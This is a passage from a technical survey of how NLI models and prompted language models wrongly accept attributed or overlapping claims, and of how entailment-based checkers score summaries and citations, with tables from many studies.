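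On balance, the shortage of exceptions in MNLI makes models more likely to learn the shortcut, and better pretrained models need fewer exceptions to avoid it. Both data and pretraining matter, since RoBERTa does better than BERT with the same training data, and 405 extra pairs taught BERT to reject swapped subjects and objects.

### Whether the remedies work on reported speech

Nearly all these methods target overlap or word order rather than attribution. Most of the results are also averages over HANS or its groups, where clauses under verbs like "said" are one template among many. For instance, the learned mixin scored 60% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, but this is an average over five templates, so its score on the "said" template could be almost anything.

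In Min and colleagues' results for each template, adding training examples with swapped subjects and objects raised accuracy on clauses under verbs like "said" from 17% to 25%, 28% and 22% for the three amounts added. Accuracy on "probably" also stayed low, rising from 6% to 13%, 25% and 13%. So BERT can learn to track who did what to whom while still treating most attributed claims as entailed.

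One of McCoy and colleagues' experiments with withheld templates gave a more promising result. The added pairs included clauses under "if", "because", "probably" and "certainly", but none under verbs like "said" or "remembered". After training on these pairs, BERT rejected 98% of the clauses under "said", far above the range of 2% to 42% among the 100 copies trained on MNLI alone. But it also rejected 57% of the clauses under "remembered", which do follow. The table compares how often BERT accepted the two kinds of clause. A perfect model would accept all of those that follow and none of the others, a difference of 100 points.

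| Words around the clause | Training | Accepted when the clause follows | Accepted when it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "remembered that" / "said that" | MNLI | 99% | 78% | 21 points |
| "remembered that" / "said that" | MNLI and other templates | 43% | 2% | 41 points |
| "certainly" / "probably" | MNLI | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| "certainly" / "probably" | MNLI and other templates | 96% | 16% | 80 points |
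| "because" / "unless" | MNLI | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| "because" / "unless" | MNLI and other templates | 3% | 0% | 3 points |

For adverbs, BERT learned almost exactly the right distinction from the other templates. For verbs, it got better at telling the two kinds apart, but much of the 98% comes from a new tendency to reject any clause under a verb. For conjunctions, it lost a distinction it had partly made before and rejected nearly everything. A support checker trained this way would catch most attributed claims, but it would also reject many claims the source does assert, such as one introduced by "the auditor remembered that".

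Training a model on verbs that introduce claims can replace one error with another. In an experiment by Yanaka and colleagues, BERT learned to reject attributed claims but also to accept nearly anything after a verb like "realized".

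## Whether large language models make the same errors

A large language model that answers NLI questions from a prompt has usually not been fine-tuned on MNLI, so it has had less chance to learn that shared words mean entailment. It could still have learned the shortcut elsewhere, since its training text may include MNLI itself and surely includes many news stories in which what somebody said turned out to be true.

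### Prompted models on HANS

In 2022, the developers of Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model with 530 billion parameters, gave it HANS pairs in prompts. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *ChatGPT and Simple Linguistic Inferences*, tested ChatGPT on a small portion of HANS. ChatGPT seemed to use the lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics much less than the models McCoy and colleagues had tested, but it did appear to use the constituent heuristic, which leads a model to treat attributed claims as entailed.

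In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) report scores for three later models with downloadable weights. They prompted each model first with no solved examples and then with three from MNLI.

| Model | MNLI, no examples | HANS, no examples | MNLI, three examples | HANS, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 88.6% | 79.8% |
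| Gemma3-27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 84.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 75.9% | 69.9% |

All three scored well above the 50% baseline. But the far smaller RoBERTa-large had reached 82.1% after ordinary training on MNLI, about the same as GPT-4o, so size helped less than one might expect. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differ. These figures are averages over both labels, so they don't show how many errors were false entailments.

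The scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not on HANS, so the results above don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 pass or fail HANS.

### Several cues at once

Sun and colleagues tested which surface cues still sway a newer model, GPT-5.1, using sets of 3,000 MNLI pairs. In each set, the pairs shared one cue and the labels were equally frequent, so a model unaffected by the cue should give each label about a third of the time. When the two texts were very similar in meaning, as measured by the automatic metric BERTScore, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 40.7% of the pairs and "neutral" for only 24.0%. When they were dissimilar, it answered "neutral" for 44.0%. It also leaned toward entailment when the texts shared more than 80% of their words, and when either contained a speculative word such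 as "might".

A seven-point bias is small compared with BERT's, and some of it may reflect doubtful MNLI labels rather than errors by the model. Sun and colleagues suspected that several small biases would add up. They wrote 6,000 pairs with five cues that favor entailment: high overlap, high similarity, a much shorter hypothesis, a speculative word, and the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. Each pair in a second set of 6,000 has three of the five cues. The table gives accuracy when the models answered at once and when they reasoned first.

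| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The five-cue scores look very low, but the neutral pairs in that set are odd. In one of them, the premise describes what Alex, a constable, does, and the hypothesis says that "he" might do it. Sun and colleagues label the pair neutral only because Alex could be a woman. Most readers would take "he" to mean Alex and accept the hypothesis. A model that did the same and got everything else right would score 67%, not far above the results in the table. The low scores therefore measure how readily models assume someone's gender at least as much as any reliance on shared words.

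Gender can't explain all the errors. The models also did worse on contradictions than on entailments, so they probably do lean somewhat toward entailment. Sun and colleagues consider the benefit of reasoning too small to justify its cost, but reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17 points with three cues.

### Shared words inside the network

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked at how models represent sentences internally. At each layer of a network, they turned a sentence into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the distances between embeddings. Each test item had a sentence a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor q that reuses most of the words of a but means something else. For "The bank misled the regulator", the paraphrase could be "The regulator was deceived by the bank" and the distractor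 "The regulator misled the bank". A layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair:

distance(a, p) < min[distance(a, q), distance(p, q)]

Shared words caused failures at every depth of the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, though less often in the later layers. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, helped mainly in the later layers. Models built to produce embeddings almost never failed when the distractor only named a different person or place, but they struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

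These results concern distances between embeddings, and Rizwan and colleagues did not ask any model for an NLI label. Work by Bhaskar and colleagues on BERT suggests that a network can strongly encode which words occur and still draw the right conclusion from them. The risk is more direct for software that only compares embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reuse an article's wording without summarizing it. BERTScore rated these texts at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases, while BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%. All the models in the study have downloadable weights, so the study does not show how closed models such as GPT or Claude represent such sentences.

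A Japanese test comes closer to measuring how a recent closed model handles misleading overlap. In Japanese, "Only Taro came" (*Taro-shika ko-nakatta*) and "Taro did not come" (*Taro-wa ko-nakatta*) differ in a single particle but contradict each other. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, Mikami and Yanaka (2026) built 5,737 NLI pairs around such particles and tested seven models, including GPT-5.2. The models did well on straightforward pairs, and changing the other words in a sentence rarely changed their answers. But all seven struggled with sentences that look alike and differ in meaning, and they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Mikami and Yanaka cautiously suggest that the models rely too much on surface similarity.

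### "Allegedly", "realized" and "hope"

The language models of 2023 made more errors on attributed claims than on word order. Basmov and colleagues wrote 80 pairs in which the premise contains a word like "allegedly" and the hypothesis omits it, as in "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" and "These persons were inhabiting the home". They asked ChatGPT whether, given the premise, the hypothesis was true, false or neutral. The right answer is always "neutral", but ChatGPT chose it for 12.5% of the pairs and answered "true", meaning entailment, for 82.5%.

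When Basmov and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly what such adverbs mean, it correctly explained that they leave the claim unconfirmed, but it mostly failed to apply this knowledge when judging whether one sentence entailed another.

Basmov and colleagues then put the premises of several kinds of pair inside longer sentences. Some of these sentences began with a presupposition trigger, an expression such as "realized that" or "was aware that" that presents what follows as fact. These triggers don't change the correct label. Other sentences began with a non-factive expression such as "thought that" or "I hope", which makes every pair neutral. The table shows how often ChatGPT answered "entailment", with the correct figure in brackets.

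| Type of pair | Premise alone | After a presupposition trigger | After a non-factive expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue was hungry. → Someone was hungry. | 52.5% (100%) | 78.8% (100%) | 60.0% (0%) |
| John saw a dog. → John saw an animal. | 55.3% (100%) | 76.5% (100%) | 68.0% (0%) |
| John saw an animal. → John saw a dog. | 35.4% (0%) | 49.0% (0%) | 52.0% (0%) |
| John allegedly saw a dog. → John saw a dog. | 82.5% (0%) | 92.5% (0%) | not tested |

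ChatGPT was more likely to conclude that someone was hungry from "John thought Sue was hungry" than from "Sue was hungry". Triggers such as "realized" and non-factive expressions such as "thought" both pushed it toward entailment, as if any introductory clause made the rest more credible. So although the triggers raised its accuracy on the first two kinds of pair, they apparently did so for the wrong reason.

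Word overlap can't explain that shift. Adding "John thought" to a premise doesn't change the proportion of the hypothesis's words that the premise contains, so an overlap rule would give the same answer as before. Word overlap may still explain part of the 82.5%, since every hypothesis in the "allegedly" pairs contains only words from its premise.

*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) expanded the study with more models, more pairs and a human comparison. All the figures below are rates of false entailment, so each should be 0%.

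| Pairs (correct answer: neutral) | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Allegedly" and eight similar adverbs | 0% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 89.9% |
| The same adverbs after a presupposition trigger | 1% | 87.8% | 86.9% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| "Someone" pairs after a non-factive expression | 0% | 51.0% | 56.7% | 97.0% | 29.7% |
| Dog-to-animal pairs after a non-factive expression | 1% | 28.8% | 60.2% | 44.0% | 34.4% |

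GPT-4 did best overall, and Basmov and colleagues say it showed the right trend because it answered "entailment" less often when non-factive expressions were added. On the "someone" pairs, however, its rate of "entailment" answers fell only from 100% to 97%. It almost always inferred, for example, that someone had given birth when the speaker only hoped that a Danish princess had. LLaMA 2 has lower error rates in the last two rows, but it answered "neutral" nearly as often without the expressions, when "neutral" was wrong.

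Readers in other experiments often believed reported claims, and a model that does the same is arguably right on the speaker-meaning view. The annotators in the human column hardly ever believed them. "Hope" and "allegedly" perhaps signal doubt more openly than "said" does, and the annotators were five people whom Basmov and colleagues already knew to be reliable. At least on these sentences, the models' answers can't be defended as the way people read.

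Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step before answering did not help it distinguish the two kinds of expression. It answered "neutral" more often after both, which raised accuracy where "neutral" was correct and lowered it where another answer was correct. Basmov and colleagues read a sample of its explanations and found that the explanation and the answer were both wrong in about half of the cases. In another 23.6%, the explanation was wrong but the answer was right.

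All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates can't be taken as representative of current models. GPT-5.1 leans toward entailment in pairs with words like "might", which is weak evidence that some of the problem remains.

### What a conditional takes for granted

Later tests of presupposition used "if" sentences, in which a presupposition may or may not hold for the sentence as a whole. "If Lisa finishes her meeting early, she'll never drive a sports car again" presupposes that Lisa has driven one before. "If Nadia adopted a cat, she will never adopt a cat again" does not presuppose that Nadia adopted a cat, because the "if" clause leaves that open. The word "again" triggers the presupposition in both sentences, so a model has to account for how the word relates to the rest of the sentence.

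In *Let's CONFER*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) built CONFER, a dataset of 18,000 pairs. Each premise contains an "if" sentence, and the hypothesis is usually the fact that sentence may take for granted. The researchers tested two models already trained on MNLI (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and four prompted language models. The table gives the share of correct answers on two types of sentence with "again", for four of the six models.

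| Type of conditional | Usual correct answer | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "if" clause raises the fact itself, as with Nadia and the cat. | Neutral | 43% | 39% | 92% | 92% |
| The "if" clause has nothing to do with the fact, as with Lisa and the sports car. | Entailment | 100% | 97% | 35% | 3% |

The two kinds of model make opposite errors. RoBERTa and DeBERTa predict entailment whether or not the hypothesis follows, much as BERT did on HANS. GPT-4o and Llama tend to reject inferences from "if" sentences, even ones that people draw without hesitation. GPT-4o, the only closed model in the study, was the most accurate of the prompted models, at 64% without examples and 66% with them. Adding examples lowered Llama's accuracy from 52% to 39%. Prompted models therefore do not always err toward entailment, and a support checker built on one could also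 miss claims that a source plainly takes for granted.

Standard theories of presupposition predict that "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, yet people conclude that he has a wife. This mismatch is called the proviso problem. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) 
tests it with about 8,500 NLI pairs on RoBERTa, DeBERTa and two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, but on no closed models.

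Without further training, RoBERTa and DeBERTa agreed with the human labels on all 900 original pairs. Every one of those labels is "entailment", so the agreement doesn't show that the models can recognize when an inference fails. Pairs in which the phrase that triggers the inference has been changed are a better test. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Titanic* again" does not imply that Nadia has watched *Star Wars*. Models that Azin and colleagues had trained on CONFER got fewer than 4% of the altered "again" pairs right. They seem to have learned to answer "entailment" for sentences of this form, whatever film is mentioned. This is also a shortcut, but it relies on sentence form rather than word overlap, since the hypothesis contains a title that the premise lacks.

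*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used ratings instead of labels to test GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers gave 90 conditionals to the four models and 120 people, and asked how likely the presupposed fact was on a scale from 0 to 7. People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause had nothing to do with the fact. For example, they thought Jack was more likely to have a wetsuit given "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" than someone was when the "if" clause said only that they like coffee. GPT-5 rated both of these examples 6. On average, its ratings were higher for irrelevant "if" clauses (6.5) than for relevant ones (5.8), and they did not correlate significantly with the human ratings. The ratings from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B correlated weakly with the human ratings,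 at between 0.21 and 0.38.

GPT-5 was not obviously wrong. "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" is a strange thing to say, but anyone who says it takes for granted that Sara has a wetsuit, which is why CONFER labels such unrelated conditionals as entailments. People in the rating study seem to have relied on how common wetsuits are, whereas GPT-5 may have been judging what the sentence presupposes. A support checker also needs to assess what the sentence presupposes.

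### Claims the model already knows

A language model can also accept a hypothesis because it remembers it from training. It affirms entailment more readily when its training text probably contained the hypothesis, whatever the premise says. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this the attestation bias and tests for it in three steps.

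1. Ask the model whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown, without showing it a premise. The answer indicates whether the model has a memory of the claim.
2. Replace the premise with a random one about the same people or things, so that it no longer entails the hypothesis. For "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas".
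3. Count how often the model still answers "entailment", separately for remembered hypotheses and for the others.

The result is a ratio of two error rates:

R = P(answers "entailment" | random premise, remembered hypothesis) / P(answers "entailment" | random premise, other hypothesis)

McKenna and colleagues divided the rate at which models wrongly accepted remembered hypotheses by the rate at which they wrongly accepted other hypotheses. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for a third model larger than GPT-3. A model that judged only from the premise would have a ratio of about 1. McKenna and colleagues also report the same kind of error in GPT-4.

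Word overlap can't easily explain these ratios. The random premises keep the names and change the verb phrase, so remembered hypotheses share about as many words with their premises as other hypotheses do. Overlap would also be the same for every model because it depends only on the premise and hypothesis, whereas attestation depends on a particular model's training data. A model can recall a hypothesis even if it shares no words with the premise.

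Suppose a model labels "Enron misled its investors" as entailed by "A former employee said that Enron misled its investors". It may have matched the words, ignored "said", or relied on training text about the Enron scandal. Changing one thing at a time can separate these explanations. If the model still labels the hypothesis as entailed when the premise is "Enron wrote to its investors", it is likely relying on training text. If it makes the original error after an invented company replaces Enron in both sentences, training text about Enron can't be the whole explanation. If it also infers that the investors misled the invented company, it is probably matching words.

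McKenna and colleagues also replaced the people and places in both texts with others of the same type. This leaves the correct label unchanged, but it changed the models' answers, and performance was worse with names that are common in the news. They conclude that models use names to look up what they have memorized. On pairs where the memorized information suggested the wrong label, some models did little better than chance.

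They also found a bias based on word frequency. A specific word such as "sprint" entails a general one such as "run", but not the reverse, and general words tend to be more common. A model can therefore often guess correctly by accepting hypotheses whose verb phrase is more common than the premise's. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the hypothesis had the more common verb phrase.

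The models in these experiments are old, and the ratios may differ for newer ones. The bias is hard to spot in use because when a model accepts a famous claim that the source never makes, the claim is usually true.

### When the user states a belief

Knowledge of the facts causes a different error on KaBLE, a benchmark that Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2025. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", with "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as the options. The answer is always "yes", because the user has just said so. Half of the 1,000 statements are false, and Suzgun and colleagues found that even capable models answered "yes" less often for those.

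Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the task with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of stating a belief. Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, averaged over the models, ranged from +50 points for "I vaguely remember that" to −14 for "I seriously doubt that", and was +28 for "I believe that". Stated confidence mattered only at 100%. The five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 80% confident", but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points at "100% confident".

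The models probably make these errors because they check whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked the fact in 43% of the answers. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives accuracy on false claims.

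| How the user states the belief | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore removed most of the problem for ordinary belief verbs. This is good evidence that the models can do the task, but weaker evidence that the instruction made them attend to the belief. "Yes" is always the correct answer here, so anything that makes a model more willing to say "yes" would also raise the score.

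Nguyen and Salim guarded against that objection in another experiment, which reduced the models' attention to the words of the claim. They added a negative number α to the score that determines the weight of each word in X, which multiplies the weight by e^α before the network rescales all the weights to add up to one:

weight ∝ exp(score + α) = e^α · exp(score)

Setting α = −2 shrinks each weight to about 14% of its size before rescaling. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on beliefs in false claims from 59% to 71%. Accuracy fell only from 83% to 80% when the question was whether X is true and the right answer for a false claim was "no", so the model had not simply become more likely to answer "yes". The method did little or nothing for the other nine models, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models in any experiment.

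In KaBLE, the model must judge whether the user holds a belief, which the statement "I believe that X" settles whether or not X is true. In an NLI test, the same statement would be the premise, the model would have to judge whether X follows, and the correct label would be "neutral". The errors look like opposites, since an NLI model wrongly accepts X while a model on KaBLE wrongly denies that the user believes it. In both cases, the model answers about the embedded claim and neglects the words around it. Given "She believes that X", such a model might accept X when it is a familiar fact and reject the whole sentence when X is a familiar falsehood, but none of these studies tested both errors on the same sentences.

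### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

Newer models can take account of the words around a claim in at least some settings. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight models and one closed model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in *Assertion and Belief*, using sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting something implies believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942. The oddness disappears if a pupil reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that", because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it.

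Most of the models made this distinction. When the story had the speaker reading aloud, their acceptance of the odd sentences rose by 40 points if they answered immediately and 53 points if they reasoned first. Their acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 15 and 6 points. A model that used only the embedded claim could not have made the distinction, because the sentence was the same in both stories.

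In this test, models judge whether a remark makes sense, not whether a claim follows from it, so it is indirect evidence about NLI. The models may also have been applying a rule described in their training data. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues asked the models what a speaker in each situation would say and which situations a speaker could be in, and the two sets of answers often didn't match.

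## Entailment as a measure of whether a source supports a claim

A support checker judges pairs that are quite different from those in HANS or MNLI, since the premise may be a whole article or several cited passages. Developers often use the labels to score an AI system rather than to check a single sentence, so errors on individual pairs can lead them to the wrong conclusion about which system is better.

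### Scoring a summary sentence by sentence

Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models did badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite a test in which standard NLI models were right about a summary's consistency 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They blamed the length of the input, because NLI models learn mostly from pairs of sentences, while the earlier tests used a whole document as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis. In one example, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

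Their method compares sentences instead.

1. Split the document into M sentences and the summary into N sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair and record the probability of entailment, E_ij, for document sentence i and summary sentence j.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability that any document sentence gives it.
4. Average these N values.

score = (1/N) · Σ_j max_i E_ij

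In the example, the three summary sentences got 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their average is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence lacks support. A second version learns from training data how to weigh all of a sentence's probabilities instead of keeping only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing gets 50%.)

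The simple version keeps only the highest probability, so a single false entailment can make an unsupported claim pass. Suppose an NLI model wrongly predicts entailment for 1% of unrelated sentence pairs, and that these errors are independent. An unsupported claim checked against 50 unrelated sentences then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, chance of passing. Real errors are not independent, and the document sentence most likely to cause one is presumably the one that shares the claim's wording, such as the auditor's accusation against the bank.

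Splitting a document can also separate facts that support a claim only when combined. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran the same checker on whole documents and on pieces of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). On a dataset of Wikipedia claims, the checker rejected 16% of supported claims when given whole documents and 36% when given pieces. Splitting reduced the share of unsupported claims it accepted only from 14% to 10%.

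### Scoring citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, applied NLI to answers that cite their sources. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system answers a question from retrieved 100-word passages and cites up to three of them for each statement. An NLI model called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters, then checks the citations. Let φ(p, h) be 1 if TRUE predicts that p entails h, and 0 otherwise. For a statement s that cites the set of passages C, citation recall is

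recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

where φ(C, s) takes all the cited passages together as the premise. The system's recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision penalizes citations that contribute nothing. A citation c counts as irrelevant if it does not entail the statement by itself and the other citations entail the statement without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

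precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Suppose the statement "The bank misled the regulator and later paid a fine" cites two passages, one that states both facts and one that mentions only the fine. Together they entail the statement, so its recall is 1. The second passage does not entail the whole statement and is not needed alongside the first, so it counts as irrelevant under the rule and precision is one half. A reader might still find that citation useful. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar case in which a reasonable citation counts as redundant under the rule.

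Many later papers report the two measures together as citation F1, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's verdicts matched human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% of the time on precision. Some of the disagreement on precision arises because TRUE cannot detect partial support.

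The definition of precision can matter more than the differences between systems. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same answers under ALCE's rule and an alternative rule. GPT-3.5's precision is 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under the alternative. Among seven models that used the same prompting method, Llama 2 7B ranks first under ALCE's rule and sixth under the alternative, while Llama 3 8B moves from sixth to first.

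A system can get a nearly perfect citation score by copying a retrieved passage and citing it. The score is correct, since the passage supports the copied text, but the copy may not answer the question. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and correctness. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall, which raised its average recall on one dataset from 73.6% to 84.8%. Choosing answers with the same NLI model that later scores them will favor answers that the model wrongly marks as supported. But people also rated the chosen answers' citations as better, so at least part of the gain was real.

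Developers also use entailment to evaluate citations in commercial products. In *Cite Before You Speak*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evaluated a shopping assistant at Amazon. They counted a citation as correct only if a prompted large language model judged that the cited review or product description entailed the assistant's sentence on its own. By this measure, 71% of the assistant's citations on real customer questions were correct.

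### How a worse system can score higher

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a checker passes 95% of supported claims, 10% of unsupported claims worded differently from the source, and 80% of unsupported claims that reuse the source's words. Two systems write 100 claims each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 70 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims | 30, reusing the source's words | 20, in new words |
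| Supported claims that pass | 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 | 0.95 × 80 = 76 |
| Unsupported claims that pass | 0.80 × 30 = 24 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 |
| Score | 90.5 | 78 |

System A makes 50% more unsupported claims than B but scores 12.5 points higher. If A, like B, had made its errors in new words, it would have scored 66.5 + 3 = 69.5, and the ranking would have been right. The checker's error rates reverse the order here only because the two systems make different kinds of errors.

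System B would need 95 supported claims out of 100 to outscore system A. A system that reused the source's words and got every claim wrong would score 80, still higher than B. A writing tool that tends to drop "the auditor said" would resemble system A, because its unsupported claims would repeat the source almost word for word.

### Evidence that checkers follow surface features

Godbole and Jia measured how checkers' errors vary with word overlap. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three models from the MiniCheck series, which its developers trained specifically to check claims against documents. The test data came from 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. For each claim, Godbole and Jia calculated ROUGE-2 precision, the share of its pairs of neighboring words that also occur in the document:

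ROUGE-2 precision = (word pairs of the claim found in the document) / (word pairs in the claim)

"The bank misled the regulator" has four pairs of adjacent words: "the bank", "bank misled", "misled the" and "the regulator". All four occur in "The auditor said the bank misled the regulator", so the claim scores 1, although the source only attributes it to the auditor. The reversed claim, "The regulator misled the bank", scores 0.75 because three of its four pairs occur in the source and "regulator misled" does not.

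In summaries and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low, which penalizes systems that paraphrase. The invented example relies on these two tendencies, but its gap between 80% and 10% is an assumption.

This is direct evidence that errors depend on overlap, but it doesn't show that overlap causes all of them, because Godbole and Jia sorted existing claims and did not rewrite any. An unsupported claim that copies most of its source often has just one small error, which even a checker that ignored overlap would find hard to spot.

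Their error rates for two sets of news summaries fit the same pattern. Systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail tend to stay close to the article's wording, while those trained on XSum reword more.

| Checker | Unsupported but accepted: CNN/Daily Mail | Unsupported but accepted: XSum | Supported but rejected: CNN/Daily Mail | Supported but rejected: XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 71.2% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 27.7% |
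| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.3% | 25.8% | 11.0% | 32.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 69.5% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 59.3% | 36.6% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 66.1% | 26.4% | 14.8% | 40.4% |

All five checkers accepted the CNN/Daily Mail summaries far more often, whether or not the article supported them. But the comparison only suggests an effect of overlap, because the sets differ in other ways and some of the labels are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, rechecked a sample that included 47 CNN/Daily Mail summaries labeled unsupported, and concluded that about a third of them were supported. The table counts a checker as wrong for correctly accepting those summaries.

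Changing a text and scoring it again gives better evidence of what a checker responds to. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, did this with six automatic methods, including SummaC, a MiniCheck model and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. They added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. This raised the scores from SummaC and three specially trained models by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error did for some methods. SummaC's scores did not rise when people corrected the errors. In an extreme example chosen for illustration, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the phrase was added after it.

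The added phrases don't come from the source, so these results show sensitivity to surface features in general, not to overlap specifically. Ramprasad and Wallace also appended random sentences from the source to inaccurate summaries. Scores from most of the methods rose, often by at least as much as they did after a real correction. This increased overlap, but a checker that averages over sentences would give a higher score even if it judged every sentence correctly. In the SummaC example, adding a copied sentence whose entailment probability is 1 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the unsupported sentence stayed in the summary.

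In another test, they trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six methods did worse on the hard summaries, where surface features are misleading. Performance dropped most for SummaC and an older method based on question answering.

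GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six, and the added phrases hardly affected it. But it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace altered documents to state something false, then had the model score two claims, one that matched the altered document and one that was true but contradicted it. The model gave the true claim the higher score in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it gave the unsupported claim the higher score in only 0.2% of cases.

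A study of irrelevant sources suggests that word overlap may mislead NLI models, but it does not isolate the effect of overlap. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built RefNLI, a set of 1,143 claims paired with Wikipedia sentences. They found the sentences by word-matching search and kept pairs in which the sentence probably came from the wrong article but an NLI model had still predicted entailment or contradiction. For example, the model predicted that a sentence saying only that the *Buffy* comics are based on the television series entailed the claim that *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* is exclusively a Japanese television series.

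When Chen and colleagues labeled the pairs themselves, only 37 were entailments and 66 were contradictions. They then tested other models on the same pairs.

| Model | Correct among its "entailment" answers | Correct among its "contradiction" answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large trained on MNLI | 63% | 11% |
| T5-large trained on five NLI datasets | 26% | 16% |
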